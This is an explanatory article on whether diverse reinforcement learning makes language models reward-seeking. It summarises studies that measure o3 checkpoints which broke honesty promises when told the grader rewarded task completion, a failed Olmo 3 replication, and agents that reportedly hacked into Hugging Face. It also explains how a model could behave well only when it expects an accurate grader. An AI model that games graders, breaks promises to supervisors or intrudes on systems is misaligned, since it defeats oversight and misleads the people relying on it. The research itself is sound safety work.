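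Another comment points out that arithmetic also transfers between many tasks and has nothing to do with reward. This is a good objection to treating the model as a prediction about reward-seeking alone, because the same equations would apply to checking one's work or reading instructions carefully. The equations show why diversity favours strategies that transfer, but which strategy wins depends on quantities that nobody had measured when the post appeared. The post proposes using fine-tuning to set the initial rate of reward-seeking and its advantage, then testing whether a rarer strategy can take over when there are more environments.

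### Traits under a fixed training budget

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is any feature of a model's behaviour whose frequency one can measure, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to replace verbal arguments about what reinforcement learning favours with comparable measurements. The researchers checked it on several models and training procedures.

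The toy model adds environments without counting the extra computation they require, but computation is limited in real training. If the total is fixed, adding environments leaves less practice in each, which should favour strategies that work across environments. Suppose training lasts 100,000 episodes, split evenly among the environments. A habit that is useful in only one environment gets 10,000 episodes of practice if there are 10 environments, but only 100 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere and transfers fully can improve in all 100,000 episodes in both cases.

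In Procgen, the same tendency is useful because the strategies that work across levels include the skills needed to play the game. For language models, it is harder to tell in advance whether the result will be good. Training on varied tasks weakens habits specific to one task, many of which are shortcuts, but it can reward a general ability to satisfy graders as well as a general ability to solve problems.

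### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure the second ability directly. Behaviour during training can't distinguish a model that does what users want from one that does what the grader rewards when both lead to the same answers. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In one set of tests, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so some of these actions came without any such reasoning.

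Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking by a causal test, in which they change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. The method has three steps:

1. Write two matching sets of artificial documents. In one, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences.
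2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the documents, and compare how often each copy shows the behaviour.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a model might not accept many of the instilled beliefs because they are implausible. One such belief is that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops. A capable model might also recognise the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected the graders to reward that.

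The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) from an o3 run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises its supervisor that it will be honest, then has to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
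|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as in the first condition, so the claim that the grader rewards honesty was mainly responsible for the change in its behaviour. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level, possibly because they made honesty more prominent in general. This makes the absolute percentages hard to interpret, but the difference between the two columns still measures how much the grader's supposed preference matters.

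A broader test used 14 coding evaluations and three harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the grader's supposed preference conflicted with someone else's, later checkpoints followed the grader's more often. Their choices between two authorities other than the grader changed little over training. This control matters because later checkpoints might simply have absorbed the documents better, which should have made them more sensitive to every authority. The strength of the trend varied considerably between evaluations.

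Training a model to cheat also had a large effect. The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to reward-hack shifted by 86. Reward-hacking differs from reward-seeking, but this suggests that learning to reward-hack can strengthen reward-seeking.

The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. They don't show whether more environments cause the increase, because the checkpoints differ in length of training, not variety of tasks. They also come from a single training run.

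### The attempt with Olmo 3

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on o3 because its checkpoints are not public. Olmo 3 is an open language model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the contrastive method to these versions and did not find the effect.

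This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces a reward-seeker. Its implications for o3 are less clear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, which would fit the toy model's prediction that reward-seeking stays rare below the critical diversity. Fine-tuning may also have changed Olmo's beliefs about the grader less effectively. vigji published the documents and the outputs, so others can look into these possibilities.

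Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. In one example, AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Meinke argues that training had surely not rewarded that particular action, so the agents must have derived it from a more general pursuit of high scores. Højmark and colleagues also cite several models from different developers that reasoned about their graders without prompting. The Olmo result suggests that not every model has converged in this way, and the convergence may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model has had.

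### A grader in every environment

The usual remedy for a shortcut is to add environments where it fails. If the coin is sometimes on the left, running to the right no longer earns the full reward. Højmark and colleagues explain that this may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards gets a high reward in every environment, including any that engineers add to expose it.

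Suppose automatic tests grade a model's programs, and 3% of the tests are faulty and accept only a wrong answer. A model that always does what the user intended passes 97% of the tests, while one that correctly anticipates the tests passes all of them. The difference is still three percentage points with ten times as many tasks if the proportion of faulty tests stays the same. If the faults vary from task to task, a model can't rely on a fixed trick for long, but it can still gain by anticipating each test. Varied graders therefore reward the ability to recognise the current grader, much as varied text rewards a language model for recognising the source of each passage.

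When the tests have no faults, the two strategies earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on which one is more common at the start, easier to improve and better at transferring. When the tests have faults, the unintended strategy earns more reward on average. Methods that look for invariance might not help. In the river regression, IRM could reject the gauge because its relation to the river level differed between valleys. But the relation between satisfying the grader and earning a reward is the same in every training environment, so it meets IRM's criterion for a stable relation.

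This weakens the hope that enough variety will leave only the intended rule. Parascandolo and colleagues' two chess books had different hints, so learning to play was the only strategy that worked in both. If every book had an answer key at the back, looking up the answer would work in all of them and fail only when the reader had to play an opponent without the key. Similarly, a reward-seeking model may behave well when it expects an accurate grader, but differently when it expects no grader or one it can fool.

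Training against bad behaviour may not solve this, because the model can get better at predicting what the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues mention inoculation prompting as a partial remedy. It changes the instructions during training so that the rewarded behaviour is closer to what the model was asked to do. This reduces the conflict between the instructions and the reward, but it can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations. *Physics of RL* does not mention that many training procedures penalise long reasoning. If predicting the grader takes extra steps that solving the task directly doesn't, such a penalty would give the direct approach an advantage that also transfers between environments.
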